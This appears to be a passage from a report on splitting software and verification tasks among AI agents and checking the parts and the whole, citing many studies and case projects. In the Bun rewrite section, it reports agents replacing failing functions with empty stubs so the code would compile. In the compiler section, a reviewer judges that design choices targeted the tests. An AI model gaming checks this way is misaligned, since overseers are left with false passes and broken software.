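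The VeriFast study includes a small test of division. In a pilot with 45 functions, GPT-4o verified 64% when it received one function at a time with retrieved extracts from VeriFast's tutorial. None of the seven other methods exceeded 56%, including one that used the same kind of extracts but showed the whole program. When Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten models, the one-function and whole-program versions of this method tied, with a median of 16 of the 45 functions verified. So working one function at a time did not clearly help or hurt.

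### Contracts for functions that have to fit together

Each promise in the word-count contracts has to cover what the next function needs, which most specifications for single functions don't have to do. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Local Success Does Not Compose* with DafnyCOMP, a set of 400 programs in Dafny, the language that Breen and colleagues used for their programming-competition problems. Each program has two to five functions. In 300 of them, the functions form a chain, each passing its output to the next, and the other 100 have more complicated connections.

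On earlier single-function benchmarks, models produced work that verified more than 58% of the time. On the DafnyCOMP chains, even the strongest model produced work that verified for only 2% of programs, with eight attempts at each, and most models stayed below 1%. The specifications nearly always had correct syntax, so the problem was their content.

An earlier version of the paper, *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), describes how the benchmark's 300 original chains came about. Xu and colleagues took Python functions with fairly complicated control flow from a collection of programming exercises, connected them, and kept the combinations that passed their tests. Claude 4 Sonnet then translated the programs into Dafny and added specifications, revising them up to ten times in response to the verifier. About half of the translations verified, and Xu and colleagues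 chose 300 of those. They removed the contracts and asked 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new ones. (The best score in that version was 7%, before the revisions that led to the 2026 figure of 2%.)

Every program had passed verification before its contracts were removed, so each program worked and at least one suitable set of contracts existed. The scores were low because the models failed to find such a set, not because dividing the programs made them wrong.

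Xu and colleagues examined 900 failures from the 2025 tests and sorted them into these types:

| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts too weak, too strong or incomplete for the rest of the program | 39.2% | A function that adds up digits doesn't promise a non-negative result, which the next function requires |
| Specifications that contradict the code | 21.7% | A model writes the statement that 0 is at least 1 |
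| Faulty reasoning about repetition | 14.1% | A loop invariant is true at first but doesn't stay true |
| Other, including syntax errors and timeouts | 25.0% | |

Dividing the program creates the first type of failure. The digit-adding function always returns a non-negative number for the inputs it receives, and the next function handles such numbers correctly, but the proof fails because the first function's contract doesn't state that the result is non-negative. The second and third types can occur in a program with only one function, so more than half of the failures may have had little to do with fitting functions together.

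The fall from 58% to 2% also has several possible causes. If a model succeeded on each function 58% of the time, independently, it would get all three functions of a program right about 20% of the time. For that figure to be 2%, the success rate for each function would have to fall to about 27%. Contracts that don't fit together could cause such a fall, but so could harder functions or a harder task. The tasks did differ, since DafnyBench, one of the single-function benchmarks, removed loop invariants and other statements inside the code, while DafnyCOMP removed the contracts. Having the same models write contracts for the DafnyCOMP functions separately and then in chains would be a cleaner comparison.

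In the 2025 version, Xu and colleagues concluded that the design of current language models prevents this kind of reasoning. The comparison doesn't support that claim, because it can't separate the difficulty of combining functions from these other differences. The models named in the three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better. The results do support the weaker conclusion that an overseer shouldn't expect contracts written for each function to fit together just because a model can often complete a specification for one.

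### Checking the same program whole and in parts

Researchers were comparing divided verification with verification of the whole long before language models could write contracts. They mostly studied systems whose components run at the same time, where a verifier may have to consider every combination of the components' states. Ten components with ten states each have up to 10 billion combinations, while two groups of five have up to 100,000 each. Dividing the system therefore appears to greatly reduce the number of combinations to check, provided that somebody can describe what each group needs from the other.

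For a long time, people had to write these assumptions by hand, which made broad comparisons impractical. *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) describes a way to automate the work. A learning algorithm proposes an approximate assumption, the verifier finds counterexamples to it, and the algorithm uses them to refine the assumption. Cobleigh's thesis, *Automating and evaluating assume-guarantee reasoning* (2007), used this kind of learning to test whether division saves anything.

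In *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke studied a set of systems and properties with two verifiers. They tried every way of dividing each system into two parts, then made the system larger by adding copies of its repeated tasks. Divided verification could handle larger systems than verification of the whole "in only a few cases", and those systems were only a few sizes larger.

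They tried every two-way division, so an unlucky choice of division can't explain the poor results. Dividing the systems into more parts or finding better assumptions might have helped. But the saving in the calculation above requires a simple assumption. If the behaviour of one group depends on everything the other group does, an accurate assumption may be almost as complicated as the other group, and the verifier gains little. Cobleigh and colleagues called their results discouraging and argued for more experiments of this kind.

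Language models can now propose the assumptions. *CONVER* (Pirzada, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that starts from a property of a whole C program and prompts a model for function contracts just strong enough to prove it. These contracts are easier to write than full specifications because they guarantee less. For example, if the overseer only wants to prove that the word-count program never returns a word containing a space, the splitter's contract has to rule out spaces but can ignore hyphens and capitals.

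The tool, ConVer, uses a conventional verifier for two checks. The first replaces each function with its contract and checks that the property of the whole program follows. The second checks that each function's code meets its contract. If the first check fails, the contracts are too weak, so the model strengthens them. If the second fails, a contract is too strong for its function, so the model relaxes it. Fixing one check can make the other fail, and for some programs the model never finds contracts that pass both. In four or five cases, the property followed from the contracts, but at least one function couldn't meet its contract.

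A bad contract wastes time but shouldn't lead ConVer to accept a faulty program, because the model only proposes contracts and the verifier decides. Pirzada and colleagues mention one exception, which is that the verifier can't check some restrictions on what a function may change through a pointer (a reference to a location in memory).

ConVer verified between 37 and 43 of 45 simple C programs (82% to 96%), depending on which of three language models wrote the contracts. This is much better than the 2% on DafnyCOMP, but the programs were usually under 100 lines long, and each had only one property to prove. The verifier's contracts can't express statements about every item in a list, such as the splitter's promise that every word is in lower case, so Pirzada and colleagues chose programs that didn't need them. They also don't report how many of the 45 programs the verifier could have handled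 without division, so the high success rate doesn't show that division helped.

A second set of 24 programs does allow that comparison. Each is about 2,000 to 4,300 lines long, and the verifier had ten minutes per program.

| Method | Programs verified, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Whole program | 10 |
| Divided, contracts by Qwen3.5-Plus | 11 |
| Divided, contracts by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 |
| Divided, contracts by GPT-OSS 120b | 15 |

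All 14 failures of whole-program verification were timeouts, and division helped with some of these because each function was small enough for the verifier to finish checking. Division gained five programs with GPT-OSS but only one with Qwen, so for an overseer using Qwen, the choice of model mattered more than the decision to divide. Pirzada and colleagues ran each configuration once, so a difference of one program could be chance. Still, the results give an overseer a good reason to divide a program when the verifier can't finish checking it whole.

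Li and Song tested division without a conventional verifier or formal contracts. Their system, NLForge, looks for memory errors in C programs by asking a language model to summarise each function in ordinary language. The summaries include requirements, such as that a piece of memory must not already have been released. The model starts with functions that don't depend on others, then uses their summaries to check the functions that call them. For comparison, Li and Song gave the same models each whole program at once.

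Adding up their results for three models gives the following totals. ("Missed errors" are faulty programs that the model called safe, and "false alarms" are safe programs that it called faulty. The paper's formal definition of a positive result is the other way round, but its scoring and discussion use this meaning.)

| Programs | Missed errors, whole | Missed errors, divided | False alarms, whole | False alarms, divided |
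|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short synthetic tests | 48 | 56 | 523 | 416 |
| Programs with linked lists, arrays and similar data | 169 | 128 | 328 | 522 |
| Programs with complicated control flow, many from real software | 84 | 32 | 12 | 10 |
| Total | 301 | 216 | 863 | 948 |

Division reduced missed errors by 85 and added 85 false alarms, so the total number of wrong judgments stayed at 1,164 out of 7,642. This is still an improvement for an overseer who mainly wants to avoid missing errors. The software-verification competition that supplied the programs also penalizes missed errors more heavily, deducting 32 points for a missed error and 16 for a false alarm.

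The clearest benefit was on the programs with complicated control flow, where missed errors fell by more than half without extra false alarms. These programs most resemble the ones an overseer would want to divide, because they are long and facts about memory have to pass between many functions. On the programs with linked lists and arrays, the model had to describe more complicated arrangements of memory in its summaries, and false alarms rose by 194. Li and Song warn that if a summary omits a condition or contains a mistake, the error can spread to every function that relies on that summary.

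The combined totals also don't show the large differences between models. With division, missed errors fell from 218 to 97 for a compressed version of Qwen3.5-27B and from 18 to 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but false alarms increased for both. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, false alarms fell from 490 to 364, but missed errors rose from 65 to 113. An overseer who switched to divided checking because of the combined totals would miss more errors with Gemini, so both methods are worth trying first on programs with known errors.

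## Dividing the work while keeping the check on the whole

An overseer who has a good test for a finished program may not need contracts for its functions. The workers can divide the task however they like, and the overseer can test only the program they assemble. This is the easiest way to divide the work and keep the check on the whole, but it works only if the workers eventually assemble a program that passes.

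### Testing only the assembled answer

Suppose the overseer of the word-count program asks for several versions of each function and gives no instructions about hyphens or capitals. One splitter keeps hyphens and changes capitals to lower case, another keeps both hyphens and capitals, and a third deletes hyphens. One counter ignores capitals, and another treats "Re-do" and "re-do" as different words. With a single selector, these functions make six possible programs. Given "Re-do re-do redo", three of them return "re-do", which is correct, two return "redo", and one ends in a three-way tie. The overseer keeps one of the three correct programs. The splitter that keeps both hyphens and capitals works with only one of the counters, and the overseer can learn this from the test without anybody comparing contracts.

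*Parsel* (Zelikman, Huang and colleagues, 2022) automated this method. A language model outlines a program as a set of functions described in ordinary language and writes several versions of each. The system then tries combinations of these versions until one passes the tests. If a function has no tests of its own, the system uses the tests of the functions that call it.

Combining versions can make a correct program much easier to find. Suppose a program has four functions and the model writes each one correctly 30% of the time. A complete program has a 0.8% chance of being correct, and 16 programs have a 12% chance of including a correct one. But there is a 99% chance that the same 16 programs include at least one correct version of every function, so the overseer could build a correct program by combining functions from different programs. This assumes that the model's mistakes are independent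 and that correct versions always fit together, which isn't guaranteed, as in the splitter and counter example.

The drawback is the number of combinations to test, which is 65,536 for four functions with 16 versions each and grows 16-fold with each extra function. If each function had its own tests, the overseer would only have to test 64 functions, about a thousandth as many. Zelikman and colleagues argue that testing the combinations is often practical because running a program takes far less compute than having a model write one.

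Trying so many combinations also requires strong tests. If the tests pass every correct program and 2% of wrong ones, then on average about 530 correct programs and 1,300 wrong ones will pass out of the 65,536 combinations. A program that passes then has only about a 29% chance of being correct.

Parsel solved 25.5% of a set of programming-competition problems, compared with 14.5% for the best earlier method. When the same model turned the same plans directly into complete programs, it solved 6% of a sample of 100 problems, so the plans alone don't explain the improvement. On the easier HumanEval exercises, Parsel with GPT-4 raised the best published score from 67% to 85%. But GPT-4 reached 81% without dividing the task, by writing about as many complete programs and choosing among them with the same automatically generated tests, so most of that gain didn't come from division.

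Tests that a language model writes are often wrong themselves. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus*, found that when programs failed such tests, the tests were to blame in a large share of cases. Their system, FunCoder, compares versions of a function with each other instead. It asks for 11 versions, runs them all on the same inputs, and keeps the version whose outputs agree most often with the others'. The similarity of two versions f and g is

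sim(f, g) = the share of the inputs x for which f(x) = g(x),

and FunCoder chooses the version with the highest total similarity to the rest.

With GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, dividing the programs into functions raised the score from 68.3% to 78.7%. Adding tests written by the model raised it to 80.5%, and adding comparisons instead raised it to 85.4% with almost exactly the same amount of computation. But if seven of the 11 splitters delete hyphens and the customer wants to keep them, FunCoder will probably choose one of the seven. It settles an ambiguous instruction by picking the most common reading, so the overseer still needs the test of the whole program to find out whether that reading was right.

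*Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study of who should choose the division, in systems where one model proposes an intermediate result and another writes an operation to produce it. For example, a program can turn the list 9, 1, 4, 0, 1 into 14, 4 by subtracting 2 from every number, keeping the positive results and doubling them, so a good first target is 7, −1, 2, −2, −1. The system checks only whether the steps so far have produced the final answer, not whether each operation hits its target.

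Developers had usually trained the first model to copy the intermediate results of a reference solution. Zenkner and colleagues also rewarded it for choosing targets that the second model could easily reach. On two sets of list problems, the retrained model copied the reference results less often, but the system solved more tasks. These included tasks that the system failed even when it was given the reference results. Fewer than 2% of its solutions to those tasks matched the reference program.

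An overseer who tests only the final answer can therefore accept whatever division suits the workers, even one that a person wouldn't have chosen. But a useless step can also go unnoticed and use up one of the limited number of steps the system may take. By contrast, the method in *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (2026) writes each function to meet a logical specification, but assumes that somebody has already made the plan that supplies these specifications.

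### Using a test suite that already exists

Few projects start with a test of the whole that could justify ignoring the parts, but a rewrite of an existing program may inherit one. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using up to about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at a time to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun already had a suite of about 60,000 tests written in TypeScript, which Bun can run, so the same suite could check both the old program and the new one.

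The agents translated 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. At first, none of the code worked. The agents then divided about 16,000 compiler errors among themselves, and then the failing tests. Within two days of the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. The entire test suite passed on all six platforms on 14 May 2026, 11 days after the work began. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

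Reviewers compared each translation with the original file, so this isn't a pure example of leaving the parts unchecked. They could make that comparison because the old program served as a specification for every part. The word-count programmers have no old splitter to use as a specification for handling hyphens.

The project also shows that some checks on parts prove little. When Sumner told the agents to make every part of the program compile, some of them replaced functions that had errors with empty ones, which compile without errors. Sumner then instructed the reviewers to reject such workarounds. Before accepting the finished program, he confirmed that the tests were running, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

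Even so, the new version had 19 known faults that the old one didn't have, all of which Sumner says the team has fixed. One involved a command that added a file to a list used for reloading web pages. The command runs in every version of a Zig program, but its Rust equivalent is left out of the released version, so reloading sometimes failed for users even though it worked in the developers' version. In another case, a temporary value cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new limit. If the specification was to behave exactly like the old program, the suite gave a false accept despite making more than a million comparisons.

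That may still be a good result for Bun's users, because the new version also fixes 128 faults in the old one. Sumner has an interest in the project's success, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. But there is some outside evidence that the new version works in practice. In July, Willison (2026) found the new version of Bun in the copy of Anthropic's coding tool on his own computer.

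### Finding the fault when the whole fails

A failed test of the whole shows that something is wrong but not where. In late 2018, Ought ran a relay in which volunteers each worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to someone new. The problems came from Project Euler, a website that automatically checks a final number, so nobody needed to check the steps along the way. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four, though 15 of the 40 were worked on by five people or fewer. One problem went through 41 people without being solved. Its code had a mistake in a single line that was still there at the end, and the website's check could have shown that the answer was wrong but not which line to fix.

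An overseer can locate such a fault much more easily with a reference oracle that can do the work of individual parts. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, built a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. No agent managed the others. Each chose its own task and left a file announcing its choice so that the others would pick something else.

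At first, the work was easy to divide because the compiler had hundreds of separate tests to pass, and each agent could work on a different failure. When the pass rate reached 99%, each agent moved on to compiling a different small existing program. Progress stopped when they tried the Linux kernel, because compiling it was a single task with a single result. Every agent ran into the same fault, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

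Carlini's solution was to compile most of the kernel with GCC, an established C compiler. Each agent compiled a random selection of files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the selected files weren't causing the problem. If it failed, the agent switched some of them to GCC and tried again, to narrow down the cause. This works because a C compiler translates each file separately, and files from different compilers can usually run together. The test was still whether the whole kernel worked, so nobody had to specify the correct instructions for any file.

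Suppose the kernel has 1,024 files (the real one has many more), and the new compiler mistranslates 20 of them. An agent that uses the new compiler for a random 5% of the files will mistranslate about one of the 20 on average. Another agent's selection will probably contain a different one, so the two can work on different faults.

To find a single faulty file among a kernel's 1,024, an agent compiles 512 of them with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel fails, the faulty file is one of the 512; otherwise it is in the other half. The agent repeats this with 256 files, then 128, and so on. Ten kernels are enough, because 2^10 = 1,024.

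Even when this worked, Carlini found pairs of files that failed together, although each worked when GCC compiled the other. Simple halving rarely isolates such a pair, because the first division has about a 50% chance of separating the two files. Once they are separated, the kernel works with either half compiled by the new compiler, so an agent that tests only the first half will conclude that the fault is in the second and eventually blame a file that works. The pair has only a 1 in 1,023 chance of staying together through all nine divisions needed to isolate it.

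Carlini used delta debugging to find these pairs. One version starts when the agent finds that both halves work separately but fail together. The agent keeps using the new compiler for the whole first half and searches the second half for the file that makes the kernel fail, which takes nine more kernels. It then keeps only that file from the second half and searches the first half for its partner, which takes another nine. Including the two kernels that tested the halves, the total is 20, while trying every pair could take 523,776.

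These searches require a kernel that fails consistently, because one accidental success would send the agent to the wrong half. The parts must also connect in a standard way. If the new compiler passed data between files in a nonstandard way, a kernel compiled entirely with it might work while every mixture with GCC failed, and the agent would find apparent faults in a program that worked as a whole.

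The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, but for one of them, the x86, it still relied on GCC. Starting Linux on an x86 processor requires a piece of code smaller than 32 kilobytes, and the new compiler's version was more than 60. Carlini's demonstration also used GCC's tools for the last steps of producing a program, because the new compiler's own tools had too many bugs. When an overseer uses a reference to test the parts, the final test has to run without it, or the result may depend partly on the reference.

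Carlini also reports that the compiler failed on some existing projects, and that the programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. New features and fixes often broke something that had worked, and he couldn't fully prevent this.

Lattner (2026), who built the widely used compiler Clang, reviewed the code in an article titled *The Claude C Compiler*. He called the project a milestone and compared the result to a competent textbook compiler, but thought several design choices aimed at passing the tests instead of solving the general problem. He expected the compiler to do poorly on programs outside its test suite, and said its list of reported faults seemed to confirm this. Substitution helped the agents make the kernel work, but gave them no reason to handle code that the kernel didn't contain.

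An overseer can check for this problem with tests that the workers never see. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark made with METR, asks AI models to rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing their code. Each new program must match the original's output exactly, including on hidden tests. The overseer can make more tests by running the original program on new inputs.

Reference oracles are available only when somebody has already done the task, or at least a slower or simpler version of it, so they suit translations, replacements and faster versions of existing programs. Even then, the work may not divide well. Digital Watch's *Anthropic outlines AI agent workflows for scientific computing* describes a project to write a Boltzmann solver, a numerical program used in physics. In such a program, a small error at one stage can affect everything after it, so the project mainly used a single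 agent working through the stages in order. According to Anthropic, the agent was told to keep testing its code against CLASS, an existing solver.

### Making each part carry its own proof

If no reference is available, the workers can return evidence with their results, as certifying algorithms do. This usually takes more preparation, because somebody has to find a suitable kind of evidence for each type of subtask. But for some calculations, a quick check of the whole also works on the parts.

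One example is multiplying two matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Multiplying two matrices A and B with 1,000 rows and columns takes a billion multiplications by the usual method. To check a proposed answer C, the overseer picks a column x of 1,000 random whole numbers between 1 and a million and compares

A(Bx) with Cx.

This takes only three million multiplications. If C is correct, the two results are the same. If C contains any mistake, the chance that they match is at most one in a million.

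Suppose ten workers each calculate 100 rows of C. The overseer can do the same calculation as before and compare the 100 numbers that belong to each worker. The check still takes three million multiplications in total, because the same random column tests every row. A mismatch also identifies the worker who made the mistake.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of such tests in the late 1980s. Their *program checker* takes a program P and an input x, and may also run P on other inputs. It should almost certainly approve P if P is always correct, and report a fault if P gives a wrong answer for x. A certifying program has to produce a witness, but a program checker can test an ordinary program by running it on more inputs.

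Checking a program with random queries can provide evidence even for some answers that have no known short witness. Two graphs are isomorphic if one can be turned into the other by relabelling its points. If a program reports that graphs G and H are isomorphic, the relabelling is a witness. If it reports that they are not, the checker can secretly choose G or H at random, relabel its points at random, and ask the program whether the new graph is isomorphic to G. If the report is true, a correct program will answer yes when the checker chose G and no when it chose H. But if G and H are isomorphic, the new graph gives no information about which one the checker chose, so the program has only a 50% chance of giving the expected answer. After 20 rounds, the chance that a false report survives is about one in a million.

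This method doesn't work for every negative answer, because it needs a way to disguise one problem as another whose answer the checker knows. Nobody can disguise a range of candidate factors this way, for example. Certificates can also take a lot of computation to produce or check, as with the 200 terabytes of refutations for the Pythagorean triples problem. And a certificate for each part doesn't prove that the parts make up the whole. The ten blocks of rows obviously do, but the million cubes needed a separate proof that they did.

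In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check both the parts and the way they fit together. The worker divides a theorem into *lemmas*, smaller statements that help to prove it. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the lemmas before anyone has proved them. Others can then work on the lemmas separately, and Lean checks each proof and then the complete proof of the theorem. A bad division can waste a lot of work, but it can't make Lean accept a false theorem as long as the final version has no gaps.

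For example, the theorem might be that if n is an odd whole number, then n² − 1 is divisible by 8. Since n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1), a worker might propose any of these lemmas:

| Proposed lemma | Is it true? | Does the theorem follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Either n − 1 or n + 1 is divisible by 8 | No: for n = 3 they are 2 and 4 | Yes |
| Both n − 1 and n + 1 are even | Yes | No, it only shows that n² − 1 is divisible by 4 |
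| Both are even, and one of them is divisible by 4 | Yes | Yes |

Lean would quickly show that the second lemma isn't enough. The first is more troublesome, because the theorem follows from it and it holds for n = 7 and n = 9. Workers could spend a long time trying to prove it, and their failure wouldn't show whether it was false or just difficult.

Workers can reduce the waste by looking for a counterexample before they try to prove a lemma. A counterexample such as n = 3 proves the lemma false. But a true lemma can still be useless if it is as hard to prove as the theorem. For example, "If n is odd, n² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8" is true and enough to prove the theorem, but it only restates it.

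When a lemma turns out to be false, the worker can replace it and keep the proofs of the others. An overseer who has tested only the assembled word-count program can't rely on its individual functions in the same way, and has to retest the whole program whenever somebody replaces one.

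## Deciding which intermediate steps to check

An *intermediate check* tests one step or subtask before the workers finish the whole task. An overseer with a good test for the finished answer doesn't need intermediate checks, since a wrong answer will fail that test and the workers can try again. Saltzer, Reed and Clark's *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984) uses the example of copying a file between computers to explain why engineers might want them anyway.

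To transfer a file, one computer reads it from its disk, splits it into packets and sends them over a network. A second computer reassembles the file and writes it to its own disk. A disk could return the wrong data, a program could copy it incorrectly, the network could lose or change a packet, and either computer could crash halfway. Saltzer and colleagues recommend a test at the end rather than protection at every stage. The second computer reads its copy back from disk and calculates a checksum, a short number that almost any change to the file would alter. If it matches the checksum of the original, the transfer is complete. If not, the computers start again.

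A network that guarantees delivery removes only one of these dangers, so the transfer program still needs the final checksum. Once the program has that checksum, a better network makes retries rarer but doesn't make the accepted copy more accurate. Under this *end-to-end argument*, engineers have to justify intermediate checks by the work those checks save.

Checking each packet instead of only the whole file can avoid a lot of resending. If the network loses one packet in 100, a file of 100 packets arrives intact 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 packets arrives intact about once in 23,000 attempts. Resending only the lost packets adds about 1% to the traffic.

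Saltzer and colleagues support the argument with cases from system design, not experiments. In one network at MIT, every link checked the packets that crossed it, and programmers assumed their files were safe. But nothing protected the data inside the gateways, the computers that joined the links. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes and corrupted parts of an operating system's source code. The owners had to check their files by hand against old listings. In another case, the designers of a storage system called SWALLOW left out acknowledgements that a message had arrived, because a computer that asks for data learns that its request arrived when it receives the data. This halved the number of messages.

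### What a check on each step is worth

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time independently of the others, and the final check is free and never wrong. All 20 steps succeed in only 36% of attempts, so an overseer who restarts from the beginning after every failure needs about 2.8 attempts on average, or 56 steps counting repeats. If a perfect check follows each step and the worker immediately repeats any step that fails, the average falls to 20/0.95, or about 21 steps.

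The 21 checks save about 35 step-runs, so they pay for themselves if each costs less than about 1.65 times as much as its step. For n steps that each succeed with probability p, checking every step pays when

c < 1/p^(n − 1) − 1,

where c is the cost of a check divided by the cost of a step. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, restarting takes only 24 step-runs and the limit falls to about 0.21. A check that costs as much as the step itself is therefore worthwhile at 95% and wasteful at 99%. The length of the task matters too. With 100 steps, the limit at 99% is 1.7.

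The overseer can also check less often and repeat only the steps since the last check. The table shows the average number of step-runs for the 20-step task, excluding the work of checking.

| Perfect checks before the final one | 95% success per step | 99% success per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 24 |
| One, halfway | 33 | 22 |
| After every five steps | 26 | 21 |
| After every step | 21 | 20 |

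When each step has a 95% chance of being right, one check halfway gives almost two-thirds of the possible saving in work. It reduces the total work even if the check takes 13 times as much work as a step, provided that it detects any mistake in the first ten steps. Saltzer and colleagues describe a similar compromise for file transfers, in which the receiver periodically returns a checksum of what it has so far, and the sender resends any part that arrived damaged.

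### When errors are related or checks are imperfect

Errors often share a cause, which can make step checks much less useful. Suppose 5% of attempts begin with a misunderstanding that ruins all 20 steps, and nothing else goes wrong. Each step still succeeds 95% of the time, but restarting the whole task after each failure now takes only about 21 step-runs on average, and checking every step would save about one of them.

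A worker may also fail at the same step every time. If 5% of steps are beyond the worker's ability, 64% of 20-step tasks contain at least one such step, and the worker can't finish those tasks by retrying or restarting. A step check at least shows which step failed, so the overseer can give it to somebody else.

Step checks also make mistakes. If they miss a fifth of the errors, some attempts still fail at the end. The average then rises from 21 to about 26 step-runs, and the limit on c falls from 1.65 to 1.17. If they miss no errors but reject 10% of correct results at random, the limit is about 1.4. A check that rejects the same correct result every time is worse, because the worker can never get past it.

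Step checks are more attractive when the final check takes a lot of work. If the final check takes as much work as the 20 steps together, an overseer who restarts the task after each failure has to do that check 2.8 times on average. Checking each step is then worthwhile as long as a step check takes less than about 3.35 times as much work as the step itself.

If the final check accepts some wrong answers, step checks also affect whether the accepted answer is correct. Suppose it passes 2% of wrong answers. Without step checks, 64% of attempts end in a wrong answer, and about 3.5% of the answers that pass are wrong. With step checks that miss a fifth of the errors, 19% of attempts reach the end with a mistake, and about 0.5% of the answers that pass are wrong. Saltzer and colleagues could treat intermediate checks as purely a matter of performance because a good checksum almost never accepts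 a damaged file.

### Voting on a million steps

Restarting becomes hopeless when a task is long enough. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested step-by-step error correction on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The system, MAKER, prompted GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for one move at a time. Each prompt included a strategy for the whole puzzle, the previous move and the current position of every disk.

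MAKER kept asking for the same move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, then in the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree, a lead of k votes picks the right move with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

Meyerson and colleagues found errors in about one in 1,000 short responses. At that rate, a system that took the first answer each time would have practically no chance of finishing. Requiring a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake, and requiring a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance. They used a lead of three for the full run, which had no mistakes.

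It was a single run, and the model received the strategy in advance, so it did not have to work out how to divide the task. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that errors in choosing a strategy may be much harder to correct by voting than errors in following one. They also found that the steps have to be small. When each vote covers several moves, the answers have to match on all of them, and the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves.

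For a shorter task with a good final check, voting can take more work than restarting. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper from the AI company Lyzr, that a vote among five answers cuts a 5% error rate to 0.11%, assuming independent errors. In the 20-step task, this takes at least 100 step-runs, compared with 56 for restarting. Stopping each vote once one answer leads by two votes reduces the total to about 47, including occasional restarts. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the same rule takes 41 step-runs and restarting takes 24.

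Voting also fails if the answers share mistakes. In two runs on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, Meyerson and colleagues found no step that the model got wrong both times. But in the million-step run, one step needed 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded responses that were very long or badly formatted, because they often contained confused reasoning. Without this filter, more steps than expected would have had wrong answers in both of their first two votes.

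Even a small overlap in mistakes would have mattered. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) consider a case where a share ρ of steps produces the same result in every sample, right or wrong, while samples for the other steps are independent. If each sample is wrong with probability ε, no number of votes can bring the error rate below ρε. If ε is one in 1,000 and ρ is 1%, that limit is one error in 100,000 steps, and a million-step run would succeed about once in 36,000 attempts.

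### Losing information between steps

Each agent in the Hanoi run received the exact position of every disk. In most tasks, an agent passes on a summary, which may leave out something the next agent needs. Anchan and Sen call the resulting loss of reliability a handoff tax. The opposing attention tax is the accuracy a single agent loses as it accumulates material. Dividing the work helps when it reduces the attention tax by more than the handoff tax it adds.

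They measure a step's unreliability as g = −ln(probability of success), so that the values for successive steps add up. Suppose that g rises by λ for every token the agent has to read (a token is a word or fragment of a word), and that each step adds k tokens. Suppose also that each agent in a chain does one step and then passes on a summary of s tokens, at a cost of h in reliability. The chain beats a single agent when the number of steps exceeds

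2(h + λs) / (λk).

With the values Anchan and Sen chose as an illustration, this comes to 21.5, so the chain wins from 22 steps.

In a test of the model, gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI language model, kept the running balance of a ledger. Some transactions reversed earlier ones and identified them only by number, so the agent had to remember the amounts. One system used a single agent for the whole ledger, while the other started a new agent after every five transactions and gave it a note from the previous one. Both systems worked on the same 100 ledgers at each length.

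| Transactions | Final balance correct, single agent | Final balance correct, divided |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

They predicted the divided system's success from the single agent's error rates and a separate measurement of the handoffs, without using the divided system's results. However, they settled the details of the analysis only after all the runs were complete. For ledgers in which every step had to be right, apart from percentage fees, the predictions were within 9 percentage points at each length. They estimated that a handoff reduced success as much as a 3.5% chance of failure would, but the uncertainty range included zero. They also predicted that dividing would start to help at about 10 transactions, but they tested only longer ledgers, so the experiment doesn't show that a single agent does better on short ones.

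The single agent's error rate rose from 2.7% when it had less than 2,000 tokens to read to 71% when it had more than 36,000. The constant 95% in the 20-step calculation therefore fits poorly for an agent that keeps accumulating material. In Anchan and Sen's model, if each failed check leads to a retry of that step, a few checks of equal quality are best placed where errors are most likely, which here means late in the ledger.

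The ledgers also show how one mistake leads to others. Each fee was a percentage of the current balance. After the fiftieth transaction in the divided system, the agents got 3 of 55 fees wrong when the previous balance was right, but 283 of 340 when it was wrong. Checking the balance at each handoff might have prevented many of these errors, but the experiment included no such checks.

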